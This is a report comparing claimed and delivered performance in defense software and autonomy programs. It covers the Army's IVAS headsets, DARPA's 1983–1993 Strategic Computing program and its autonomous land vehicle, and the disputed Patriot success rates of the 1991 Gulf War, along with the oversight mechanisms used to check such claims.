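# Promised and Delivered Performance in Defense Software and Autonomy Programs

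## How defense capability claims are made and checked

Armed forces buy much of their software and many of their autonomous systems from companies. They commit the money years before anyone can know whether the product works, based on claims about what it will do, how many units will arrive, when, and at what price. This report compares such claims, made between 1983 and 2026, with what was delivered in seven cases, and examines who had forecast each result. Most of the cases are American because the United States publishes more audits and test reports than other countries.

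In 2018 the US Army began the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a program to give soldiers augmented-reality headsets for close combat. By June 2026, after three acquisition efforts, the program had produced nearly 10,000 headsets but no operational capability, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). The headsets will go into storage, though the Army may use some for testing. The GAO audits federal programs for Congress, and much of the evidence below comes from its reports.

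### From proposal to combat

A claim begins in a vendor's proposal. The vendor, the company that builds or sells the system, knows its own engineering better than any outsider will, but it usually knows much less about the networks, weather and enemy the system will meet. An optimistic bid may win the contract over a more cautious one. Program sponsors inside the military face similar pressure because they compete for the same budget. Paul Francis of GAO told a congressional committee in 2015 that this competition pushes them to project unprecedented performance at low cost and on short schedules, resulting in a culture "that encourages undue optimism." *Delusions of Success*, a 2022 conference paper on schedule forecasts by Voth, Moseley and Hawpe, quotes the passage.

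The claim then goes into a contract. The program office, the military organization responsible for the purchase's cost, schedule and performance, turns a broad promise into measurable requirements. For example, "finds enemy vehicles" becomes a probability of detection at a given range in given weather. Much of the promise can be lost in this step, so a vendor may later satisfy every clause without giving soldiers the capability it advertised. The program office knows the requirement and the budget well, but it learns about the technology largely from the vendor. It also has a reason to estimate costs low, since an honest high estimate may end the program now, while an overrun will embarrass the office only later. GAO describes a budget process in which the Pentagon must secure long-range funding before it fully understands a program's prospects, and in which officials too often measure success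 by money spent.

The vendor commonly chooses the site, scenario and operator for a demonstration, which may take place before or after the contract is signed. A successful demonstration is evidence that the system can perform a task, but poor evidence of how often it will do so, or for whom, since the audience seldom learns how many rehearsals failed. Officers in the audience may also have a stake in the result, because a program's sponsor can use a successful demonstration to defend its budget.

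In a factory test, the vendor's engineers check the product against the contract's specifications, often with government representatives watching. If the product is software, they commonly feed it simulated or recorded data. These engineers know the defects better than anyone, but they test only the conditions that someone thought to specify, and their employer wants to ship. At acceptance, the government signs for the product, sometimes with a list of defects to fix later, and pays the vendor. Both parties want the product accepted at that point. Contract terms can also define "on time" loosely. GAO found that the contractor for the F-35 fighter could deliver aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn some of the fee meant to improve on-time delivery.

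In an operational test, ordinary troops use the system. The U.S. Code defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance 3.0*, from the Pentagon's test office, adds that the test articles should represent what the factory will produce and that the enemy threat should be adequate. For major programs, the U.S. Code also bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the test, unless the Pentagon plans to have them operate, maintain and support the system in combat. This exception matters for software, which vendors' engineers often keep running in the field. Testers learn how a system behaves when people who did not build it use it, but they see only a few copies, for a short time, against a simulated enemy. They also have an incentive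 to be cautious, because they may have to answer for passing a bad system, while others bear the consequences of holding back a good one.

Combat is the last test of a system, and its results are the hardest to interpret. The operators, meaning the soldiers, sailors, aircrew and analysts who use a system and their commanders, know whether they came to rely on it, but they may not know whether it hit its intended target, and they almost never have a comparison group. A commander at war has reasons to praise a weapon, such as keeping up his troops' confidence or reassuring an ally, but he has a stronger reason to complain if it endangers his people. The vendor can advertise the product as combat-proven regardless of how well it performed.

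### The offices that check

Much of the official testimony in this sequence comes from a single chain of command. A program manager works under a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and under the acquisition executive of the Army, Navy or Air Force. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), that executive also decides whether most major programs may enter their next phase. The official who judges whether a system is ready therefore belongs to the service that wants it. Congress has set up several checks outside this chain.

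One check is the independent cost estimate. *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems* (McNicol, Tyson and colleagues, 2005) gives the legal test of independence, which is that the estimators must not work under the supervision, direction or control of the department or agency developing the system. The Pentagon began making such estimates in 1972, and Congress required them in 1983. Since 2009 they have usually come from the Pentagon's Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office (CAPE). Its analysts have no contract to win and can draw on the cost histories of many programs, though they know any one design less well than its builders. The weakness of these estimates is that they are not binding. The official who approves a major program must consider the independent estimate but may fund the program at the service's own figure. The independent estimate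 was the basis for procurement funding as a whole in only one of the 25 programs that McNicol and colleagues examined.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, also the name of the director's office) oversees operational tests and reports on them independently of the program offices. A president who removes the director must tell both houses of Congress why. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* requires a major program to complete operational testing before it moves beyond low-rate initial production, by which time the government has paid for development and the first batch.

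This check has been cut back. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), citing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not help to deploy systems quickly (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). Authorized civilian posts fell from 89 that month to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Coverage is thinnest on the "middle tier" pathway, which the services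 use to prototype or field systems quickly, with a target of five years or less. DOT&E's oversight list in February 2026 included 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The absence of a bad test report is therefore weaker evidence for a recent capability claim than it would have been before the cuts.

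GAO has no program to defend. Its auditors read program documents, send questionnaires and interview officials, so much of their information comes from the program offices and is some months old. They also have a bias toward finding problems, because problems bring them attention and few people remember a warning that proved needless. Journalists, academics and think-tank analysts have the same bias and less access to the programs.

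### Technology readiness levels

People who disagree about whether a technology "works" often have different test conditions in mind. The Pentagon distinguishes these conditions with a scale of nine technology readiness levels, whose definitions are reprinted in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle, and by level 3 they have checked their predictions about separate elements in the laboratory. At level 4, components work together in a laboratory, and at level 5 they work with reasonably realistic supporting elements in a simulated environment. Level 6 requires a representative prototype in a relevant environment, which may be a simulation. At level 7, a prototype close to the planned system runs in an operational setting, such as an aircraft or a vehicle. At level 8, the finished system has passed its developmental tests, and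 at level 9 it has performed under mission conditions.

A vendor can truthfully call a technology "demonstrated" at both technology readiness level 6 and level 9, though years of work and a large share of the risk lie between them. Programs often start at lower levels than is wise. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the middle tier pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, even though the pathway is meant to deliver systems quickly. The scale rates individual technologies, but a system can still fail because its mature parts do not work together. The scale also suits software poorly, since software that has run for years in one headquarters may break on another network or on different data.

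### The Nunn-McCurdy law

In 1982 Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy sponsored a law that requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when the unit cost of a major program grows too much. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* defines the two figures the law tracks. Program acquisition unit cost is total spending on development, procurement and construction, divided by the number of units. Procurement unit cost leaves out development and construction.

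A "significant" breach occurs when either figure rises 15 percent above the current baseline or 30 percent above the original one. For a "critical" breach, the thresholds are 25 and 50 percent, respectively. Congress added the original baseline to the law in 2006 because program offices had been avoiding breaches by resetting the baseline shortly before they reached the limit, according to the Department of Defense's glossary. The military department must notify Congress of a breach within 45 days. After a critical breach, the Pentagon must either terminate the program or certify that it is essential to national security and analyze the root cause of the cost growth. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) describes the procedure. If Congress does not receive the required reports, the U.S. Code's *Unit cost reports* and the section after it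 block new money for the program's major contracts.

A defense program can continue after a critical cost breach if it is certified. The Air Force's Sentinel missile had such a breach in January 2024, and a later estimate put its cost nearly $35 billion above the initial figure. The Air Force is restructuring the program rather than ending it.

A breach is also an imperfect sign of a bad forecast. Suppose a program spends $1 billion on development and plans to buy 100 aircraft at $10 million each, for a total of $20 million per aircraft. If the government then halves the order, total spending falls to $1.5 billion but the unit cost rises to $30 million. That 50 percent growth is a critical breach, even though the cost estimates were accurate. According to the Congressional Research Service, quantity cuts directly caused some of the 24 breaches that the Pentagon counted over the ten years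 from 2012. Conversely, a middle tier program can overrun without a breach because the law covers only major programs. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group POGO, points out that the law also ignores operating and support costs, which are generally two-thirds or more of a system's lifetime cost. Unit cost also means little for software, because additional copies cost almost nothing to make.

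### Calibration, reference classes and base rates

Many of the sources that make claims about defense capabilities have a stake in them, so it would help to know how far to trust each one. Calibration is the match between how confidently or favorably a source forecasts and how often things turn out that way. Suppose a program office says it is 90 percent sure that each of twenty deliveries will be on time. It is well calibrated if eighteen are on time and overconfident if only nine are.

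Forecasts can be wrong because of bias or noise, which call for different remedies. Suppose four projects each last 60 months. A vendor had forecast 40, 42, 38 and 40 months, and an outside analyst had forecast 40, 80, 45 and 75. Their average misses are similar, at 20 months for the vendor and 17.5 for the analyst. The vendor's forecasts are biased because they are all too short, and a buyer who had learned to multiply them by 1.5 would have missed by only 1.5 months on average. The analyst's errors are noise that averages out to zero, so no multiplier would correct them. A consistently optimistic vendor may therefore be more useful than an erratic analyst, at least until the vendor notices the buyer's adjustment and shortens its forecasts to offset it.

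In a field where most programs run late, a critic who always predicts delay will usually be right without knowing anything about the particular program. Judging a critic therefore requires counting false alarms as well as correct predictions.

A forecast should start from the outcomes of comparable past cases rather than from the speaker's confidence. Those cases are called a reference class, and the base rate is how often a given outcome occurred among them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people predict from the details of the case before them and neglect the record of similar cases, which they called "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction". Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, later turned their remedy into a forecasting method. According to Voth and colleagues, he traced bad forecasts both to honest optimism and to strategic misrepresentation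 by forecasters who know better. Voth and colleagues also note that when the Navy began its SM-6 missile in 2004, it could have looked at 18 earlier missile programs, of which 15 had run late, a base rate of 83 percent. The SM-6 came in more than three years late. Which cases are comparable is a matter of judgment, and much of the argument over any base rate is about that choice.

### Scoring the cases

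Each of the seven cases gets up to four marks, for function, quantity, date and cost. Function and quantity need separate marks because a program can deliver the quantity without the function. The Army, for example, received thousands of headsets but gained no capability from them.

| | Met | Partly met | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Ordinary units can use the promised function, and tests or operations bear it out | Some of it reaches units, or it works with serious limits | Nothing usable reaches units, or the central function fails |
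| Quantity | At least 85 percent of the promised number | Half to 85 percent | Less than half |
| Date | No more than 15 percent over the planned time | 15 to 50 percent over | More than 50 percent over, or never |
| Cost | No more than 15 percent over, after inflation | 15 to 50 percent over | More than 50 percent over |

The 15 and 50 percent cutoffs come from the lowest and highest triggers in the Nunn-McCurdy law. They are conventions, so a case near a cutoff should be decided more by argument than by its exact percentage. There is no mark where nobody made a claim about quantity or price. The name of whoever forecast the result appears beside the marks. A forecast counts only if it came before the outcome and could have proved wrong.

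It is hard to decide which version of a program's promises to score it against. GAO found that programs in trouble have generally cut quantities, scaled back promised capabilities and accepted deficient systems years late. Scoring them against their latest plans would reward them for lowering their goals. Yet some changes are sensible. GAO urges the Pentagon to move away from the traditional approach of fixing requirements at the start and toward the practice of leading companies, which revise requirements as users try successive versions. GAO still measures restructured programs against their original cost and schedule estimates. Both positions are reasonable, but they are in tension, because the more developers change software in response to users, the less the product may resemble what was first promised.

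McNicol and colleagues faced a version of this problem in their cost data. Before scoring an estimate, they adjusted for inflation, changes in total quantity, and "unforced" additions to a program's content, usually improvements in performance. Calling an addition unforced requires a judgment about whether it was a free choice or a repair to something the first plan had left out. Each of the seven cases is scored on the earliest claim that was specific enough to fail. An item abandoned because the buyer later wanted something different is not scored, but one dropped because the program could not deliver it counts as a miss, even if a revised contract records full compliance.

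## DARPA's Strategic Computing program, 1983–1993

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, published a plan to give military computers sight, speech and judgment within about ten years. DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. The promise came from the buyer rather than a vendor, and companies and universities took contracts to fulfill it.

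DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed one application for each service. The Army's was an autonomous land vehicle, a reconnaissance robot that would cross up to 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, identify targets when it arrived and report back. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", a program that would talk with a fighter pilot, monitor the aircraft's systems and advise on tactics. The Navy would get a battle management system to infer an enemy's intentions, simulate possible responses and write up the one the commander chose. All three applications would rely on research in vision, speech, natural language and "expert systems", programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The plan set targets with dates for most of this research.

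### Who set the dates

In *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, Roland and Shiman (2002) trace the program's target dates to a quarrel inside the agency. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted to fund basic technology and let uses emerge, because he thought it unrealistic to specify in advance the exact application a line of research would lead to. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had to sell the program to Congress and wanted applications, time lines and milestones. Kahn gave in on condition that no author's name appear on the plan. He then asked experts around the country where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money. Most of them belonged to the community that DARPA already funded, so many stood to gain from their own forecasts.

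The land vehicle's schedule went through another round of bargaining. Clint Kelly, who managed the project, asked computer vision researchers what they could achieve and by when, and found their answers too cautious. "I took those numbers," he recalled, "and sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers objected, and they and Kelly settled on a schedule that he considered too easy and they still considered too hard.

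The order of work made matters worse, because the applications were supposed to use the results of the new research but started at the same time or earlier. The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the land vehicle contract in August 1984, while most of the vision researchers did not have contracts until 1985 or 1986. Martin's engineers therefore built the vehicle largely from parts they could buy.

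### The land vehicle

The result was an eight-wheeled, diesel-powered box, ten feet high and fourteen feet long, with a color video camera on top. To find the road, its software reduced the red, green and blue values of each pixel to two numbers, then drew a line separating values typical of road from those typical of everything else. The method was fast, but according to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), engineers had to retune it by hand for different roads and conditions. The software then traced the road's edges and calculated a row of points along its center. A second program compared these points with the previous set, discarded implausible ones and plotted a path. A third compared the path with the vehicle's actual position and heading, taken from odometers and a gyroscopic compass, and steered by stopping the wheels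 on one side.

For the second demonstration, Martin added a laser scanner, which measured distance from the reflections of a sweeping beam. It produced a depth picture of 256 by 64 points twice a second, out to 20 meters. On the road, the software assumed the ground was flat and treated any cluster of points far enough above it as an obstacle. The scanner's limits alone ruled out the 60 km/h in DARPA's description. At that speed a vehicle covers 20 meters in 1.2 seconds, which allows two or three scans and probably leaves too little room to stop on dirt.

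The table sets the speeds in the 1983 plan, as the National Research Council reports them, beside what the vehicle did.

| Year | Planned | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Road driving at up to 10 km/h | In May, 1 km of paved road at about 3.5 km/h; in November, a longer test with a required 10 km/h on a straight, a sharp curve and a turnaround |
| 1986 | Avoiding simple fixed obstacles on the road | 4 km of road at 10 km/h |
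| 1987, road | Faster driving, on the way to 80 km/h | Top speed of 20 km/h, average of 14 km/h; passed trash cans at up to 8 km/h |
| 1987, open country | Up to 5 km/h | 3.5 to 5 km/h, with about 75 percent of runs completed |
| 1989, open country | 10 km/h | Project already canceled |
| 1990, road | 80 km/h | Project already canceled |

The vehicle stayed fairly close to its schedule until the end of 1987. The clearest slip was in obstacle avoidance. Early program schedules called for the vehicle to drive around obstacles at up to 20 km/h in 1986, but it did not do so in a formal demonstration until November 1987, and then at less than half that speed. The cross-country speeds are also better than they look, since a person driving a pickup truck managed only 10 km/h on the same course.

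However, these results came from prepared demonstrations. Martin ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 event. For the cross-country runs, the team chose routes with no obstacles under two or three feet high, because the scanner could not detect them. The National Research Council warns that such speeds are a poor guide to performance on unknown terrain. DARPA also went beyond the evidence in its publicity. It claimed that in May 1985 the vehicle had driven 100 times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle, but a Japanese laboratory had demonstrated one in 1977 that could follow white lines at up to 30 km/h.

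The vision system was fragile outside rehearsed conditions. Dirt tracked onto the pavement by heavy vehicles caused errors, as did shadows, asphalt patches and low autumn sun reflecting off pebbles in the road. The University of Maryland supplied four road-following programs. The first sometimes modeled the road as folding back under itself, the second worked only on flat ground, the third failed on curves, and the fourth was too slow on the vehicle's computers.

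DARPA kept adding demonstrations of the Autonomous Land Vehicle, and Martin Marietta narrowed its work to whatever the next one required. Researchers who had hoped to test new software on the vehicle could rarely get access. A review panel visited the site in November 1987, the day after a successful demonstration. One member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, called the program "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones, then canceled the project in April 1988. The first phase had cost over $13 million. The Army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white.

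Carnegie Mellon reached the 80 km/h target soon afterward with a different method. Its ALVINN system, a small neural network, learned to steer from examples of a person driving. By 1991 it was steering a vehicle on roads at over 80 km/h, a year after the date in the plan. ALVINN handled only the steering, so this was a much narrower achievement than DARPA had promised. Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing had discounted the method ALVINN used.

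### Speech, vision and the other two applications

DARPA had stopped funding speech recognition in 1976 for lack of progress, but under the new plan the field did better than any other. The final target, for fiscal 1992, was a system that could recognize sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, spoken by anyone, in moderate noise. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* notes that DARPA chose such figures with the applications in mind. Roland and Shiman report that systems of this kind were running by the end of the program and that results exceeded the plan's numbers. However, the plan's list of speech objectives specified vocabulary and noise but no error rate. The progress came from faster computers and from statistical methods, which let a program use neighboring words to work out whether a speaker had said "right" or "write".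 Natural language research also beat its milestones.

Vision did much worse than speech. Its targets ran from recognizing crude objects in simple terrain in fiscal 1986 to performing reconnaissance in a changing environment in 1992. By 1987 DARPA's planners had dropped the 1992 target. In the early 1990s the best systems could still do little more off the road than detect large, isolated obstacles in daylight and dry weather. More computing power had helped speech a great deal, but nobody had vision algorithms that could interpret a scene with human speed and accuracy, however fast the hardware. Expert systems did better than vision but worse than speech. Two companies failed to produce the general-purpose tool that DARPA wanted, and the applications relied on custom-built systems instead.

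The Pilot's Associate is hard to evaluate because its goals were vague. An Air Force scientist described the contract's statement of work as "an almost philosophical document" that set no detailed specifications. Contractors ran prototypes in flight simulators, but no fighter squadron received one.

Battle management went better, chiefly at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor. The developers set up a test bed near the operations room and fed it the same data the staff received, but kept it from affecting real operations. Officers tried each version, and the developers revised it. One component tracked the readiness of ships and helped allocate them. The staff came to use the test bed as a working system, and Roland and Shiman judge it the most successful of the original applications. It still fell well short of the plan, which called for a machine that could discuss strategy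 aloud with an admiral and learn from each engagement. The Navy had set the requirements for this system, whereas the Army had little involvement in the land vehicle.

### The critics

In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman wrote a critique of DARPA's plan on behalf of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a new group that had grown out of worries about nuclear war. DARPA had argued that the growing unpredictability of combat called for smarter machines. Its example was a radar that lost four aircraft when they suddenly fanned out and it tried to track them all at once. The group argued that computers were themselves unreliable and unpredictable, so commanders should trust them least in unpredictable situations. Ornstein said that AI had been "full of false promises and hype".

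The group was largely right about reliability for that decade. The land vehicle failed when it met shadows and tracked-in dirt, as the radar had failed with the fanning aircraft, because nobody had anticipated these conditions. Members also feared that the reconnaissance vehicle would soon become a robot tank, but the Army did not want even the reconnaissance vehicle. Many critics suspected that Strategic Computing was a cover for President Reagan's missile defense program, a worry that faded as the two programs separated. The warning that no one could write error-free software to control missile defenses was never tested, because the United States did not build the planned system.

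In December 1984 a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, endorsed the program, but two of its members dissented. They were Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computer, and Robert Everett, president of the research corporation Mitre. Neither had a contract to win or lose. Both doubted that AI was as mature as DARPA supposed and had reservations about the chosen applications. Brooks wrote that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". He recommended investing in powerful microcomputers, which the commercial market was already improving, and computing went roughly in that direction. Speech recognition is evidence against their doubts about AI, but they were right about the land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate.

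### DART

The program's best-known success was the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which was not one of the three applications. In a 1989 exercise, the military found serious bottlenecks in its planning for moving troops and supplies, and DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory responded with DART. A planner entered the units and cargo to be moved, with their origins, destinations and deadlines, and DART checked whether the available ships and aircraft could carry everything in time. The planner could then change the plan and try again quickly. Developers built a prototype in about eight weeks, and US Transportation Command received it early in 1991, at the start of the Gulf War's combat phase.

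The claim that DART repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in the previous thirty years is common but poorly sourced. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook attributes it to DARPA, which had an obvious interest in making it. Accounts of the savings during the war range from millions of dollars to billions. Any such figure depends on an estimate of what the same movements would have cost with the old methods, which the popular versions don't give. The timing also casts doubt on the claim, since most of the American force had reached Saudi Arabia or was on its way there by the time DART arrived. It is reasonable to believe that planners found the tool very useful without putting a number on the savings.

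DART does not count as a fulfilled promise of the 1983 plan, because the plan mentioned logistics only as a possible spin-off of battle management. The Defense Science Board panel came closer to predicting DART when it added logistics to its list of promising applications in 1984.

### From the test track to the desert races

DARPA returned to autonomous driving with three prize competitions. In March 2004 fifteen vehicles set out on a course of about 230 km through the Mojave Desert. Carnegie Mellon's went farthest, covering 12 km before it got stuck. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a course of 212 km. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours, at an average of about 31 km/h. In 2007 six vehicles completed a mock city course among other traffic, and Carnegie Mellon's won. William Whittaker, a leader of the Carnegie Mellon teams, had run the laboratory that in 1985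 proposed building the university's own test vehicle, when its researchers could not get enough time on Martin's.

Stanley drove four times as far as the scout vehicle DARPA imagined in 1983, at about half the scout's top speed, but its task was easier. The 2005 course followed desert roads and tracks, and DARPA gave the teams the route as a list of satellite-navigation points, whereas the scout was supposed to find its way by map and landmark. Stanley still had to see the road. According to R&D World, the points diverged from the drivable surface on a cliffside road near the finish, and simply following them would probably have ended Stanley's run.

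Experts had meanwhile grown more cautious. After the Army's Demo III program, a successor to the land vehicle, NIST's *Achieving Intelligent Performance in Autonomous Driving* estimated that intelligent driving on roads would take new sensors and another fifteen years at the existing level of effort, which pointed to the late 2010s. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in 2020, after far more spending than NIST had assumed. Fast off-road driving took longer. In the 2020s DARPA was still developing software to let robotic vehicles keep up with crewed ones across open country, according to AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*.

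### False or early

There is some truth in the view that DARPA was right about the land vehicle but some twenty years early. The plan estimated that the vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while powerful machines of the day could manage 30 to 40 million. Closing that gap, a factor of roughly 250 to 3,300, required eight to twelve doublings of computing power. If computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years, that takes between 12 and 23 years, which gives a date between 1995 and 2006. DARPA was betting that new parallel computers would close the gap in less than ten years. The plan therefore contained the figures for a better forecast of when the hardware would be ready. Faster hardware was not enough, however, since off-road driving at speed remained a research topic long after computers had passed DARPA's requirement.

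A missed promise may be false, meaning that no one can build what was promised, or only early, meaning that it can be built but not by the promised date. The difference would not have mattered to a commander who needed a robot scout in 1993. It matters more to research funders, because early work may train the people who later succeed, and to anyone judging the critics. Those who said the vehicle would not arrive on time were right, but anyone who took its failure as proof that machines could never drive was wrong. "Early" is also too easy an excuse, since almost any failed forecast may yet come true if it has no deadline. It is fairest to score the promise at its own date and record separately when, if ever, something comparable arrived.

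| Promise | Function | Date | Comparable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land vehicle | Missed | Missed | 2005 on desert tracks; later for fast cross-country driving |
| Pilot's Associate | Missed | Missed | Simulator prototypes only |
| Naval battle management | Partly met | Met for the part delivered | In use at Pacific Fleet headquarters during the program |

These marks are harsh for a research agency, whose milestones were mostly demonstrations. But DARPA also said that success would lead to the deployment of a new generation of military systems, and Congress funded the program partly for that reason. The program as a whole partly met its promised function, because of the Pacific Fleet's system, and missed its promised date. Quantity and cost are not marked because DARPA promised no number of vehicles and no price per vehicle.

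## Patriot missile claims in the 1991 Gulf War

Ordinary crews used the Patriot air defense system in war, whereas DARPA's land vehicle never got beyond demonstrations. For months, most people believed the Patriot had worked almost perfectly. In early 1991, Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Patriot batteries "engaged" about 44 of them, which in Pentagon usage means only that they launched at least one missile at each. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and four other scientists, who began their review for the American Physical Society, report in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999) that the official success rate for these engagements fell from 96 percent in March 1991 to 59 percent in April 1992.

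### The missile and its target

Patriot began as an antiaircraft weapon. Its radar and computer find a target, predict its path and guide an interceptor toward it. The system can launch interceptors automatically. A small radar on the interceptor sets off a charge that throws out about 900 pellets of 50 grams each, so the interceptor does not have to hit the target. To destroy a Scud's warhead, it must explode within about 5 to 10 meters of the warhead and slightly in front, because the Scud would outrun pellets released behind it.

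PAC-2, the version of Patriot meant for ballistic missiles, had a faster fuse and heavier fragments. The Army owned three PAC-2 missiles when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, put its factory on round-the-clock shifts, and about 600 PAC-2 missiles were in the region by the end of January 1991, well above the original plan, according to Richard Davis's GAO testimony, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992). The Army said PAC-2 had succeeded in all its engineering tests against missile targets.

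Iraq's Scuds behaved differently from the Soviet missiles the Army had planned for. To double the range to about 600 km, Iraqi engineers had lengthened the fuel tanks and cut the warhead from about 1,000 kg to 300 kg. The modified missile flew faster than the original and usually broke up during descent, so the warhead spiraled down ahead of a stream of debris. Crews fired 158 Patriots during the war, at least 45 percent of them at debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*.

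### How the success rate fell

Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* recalled that General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, had put Patriot's record at 33 for 33, and that President George H. W. Bush had put it at 41 out of 42. Bush also praised the system in a televised speech to workers at Raytheon's missile plant, and Raytheon's representatives made equally definite claims of success. The House Committee on Government Operations later concluded that Bush and Schwarzkopf probably did not know the claims were false.

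| Date | Who | Successes | Rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the war | Schwarzkopf | 33 of 33 | 100% | Interception |
| February 1991 | Bush | 41 of 42 | 98% | Interception |
| March 1991 | Army | 45 of 47 | 96% | Interception of a Scud that Patriots had fired at |
| May 1991 | Army | About 30 of 44 | 69% | Warhead destroyed, disabled or diverted from the defended area |
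| April 1992 | Army, revised | About 26 of 44 | 59% | As above, or the warhead's explosion much weakened |
| April 1992 | Army, high confidence only | About 11 of 44 | 25% | Warhead destroyed or disabled |
| September 1992 | GAO | About 4 of 44 | 9% | Warhead destroyed or disabled, with strong evidence |

The early figures counted interceptions without specifying what happened to the warhead. The May 1991 row uses the definition that the program office gave when it briefed similar figures in February 1992. By April 1992 the Army was separately claiming about 22 "warhead kills" and four "mission kills". It believed that Patriot had knocked the Scud off course in two of the mission kills and reduced the explosion in the other two. The Army published separate rates for Saudi Arabia (80 percent, later 70) and Israel (50 percent, later 40), which Sullivan and colleagues combined. The denominator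 excludes Scuds that were out of range or did not threaten a defended area, but includes one at Dhahran that the battery should have engaged and did not.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) examined the engagements in which the Army was most confident of a warhead kill. It found strong evidence of a kill in 9 percent of all engagements and weaker evidence in another 16 percent. The last row reflects the strength of this evidence and is not an estimate of how often Patriot worked. Raytheon's engineers later objected that GAO had never used the word "strong", but a summary of GAO's report does. Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service reviewed the Army's earlier assessment and thought its data could support only one warhead kill.

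The Army's assessment came from a small team drawn from the Patriot program office, related Army offices and Raytheon. Both the Army and Raytheon stood to benefit from a favorable result. By April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its part in the analysis.

### What could count as evidence

Crews could not see from their consoles whether they had destroyed a warhead. If an interceptor's signal stopped at the expected moment, the computer recorded a probable kill. The program office's chief engineer told GAO that the fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance, with little or no chance of destroying the target, and the system would still record a kill. An Army training office collected crews' reports by telephone and entered them in a spreadsheet, which became one of the two main sources for the 70 percent claim. Davis found several cases in which crews had reported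 destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer responsible for the spreadsheet said he had never intended it as an analysis of performance.

Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders declined to use the available portable recorders for fear that they would shut the system down. Crews could print a snapshot of the radar data by pressing a button, but continuous records would have been more useful. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) reports that the Army had such printouts for only about a fifth of the warhead kills it claimed. Just one printout showed that a Patriot had detonated on its target, and it could not prove that the warhead was destroyed.

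The other main source was a survey of ground damage in Saudi Arabia, which one engineer conducted over 5 days in February 1991 and 19 days in March. It covered about a third of the Saudi engagements. He reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when soldiers or residents had often filled the crater and removed the debris. His draft report assumed that Patriot had destroyed the warhead wherever nobody had found damage, although some units had not looked for any. It also included a photograph of a "disabled warhead" that was a fuel tank. Debris could still provide some of the best evidence of the war, such as a recovered Scud with holes made by Patriot fragments.

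Israeli teams searched sites quickly after each attack. Moshe Arens, a former defense minister, and Dan Shomron, the wartime chief of staff, said in 1993 that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The Army's 40 percent figure would mean about six interceptions. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of success, since at least one Israeli assessment counted any explosion on the ground as a failure.

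### The dispute over the news videos

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first used damage reports from Israel to challenge the Army's claims. He found more damage after Patriot arrived than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Robert Stein of Raytheon calculated from the same reports that casualties and destroyed buildings had fallen by 33 to 57 percent. Postol and his colleague George Lewis then turned to television footage and published their method in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993).

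Television cameras recorded the night sky at 30 frames a second. A Scud falling at 2 km per second moves about 70 meters between frames. The Patriot is invisible once its motor burns out, but its explosion leaves a bright cloud that stays almost still for 10 to 15 frames. Postol and Lewis used this cloud to correct for camera movement. In the first frame that showed the cloud, they measured its distance from the Scud, using the Scud's movement between frames as the scale.

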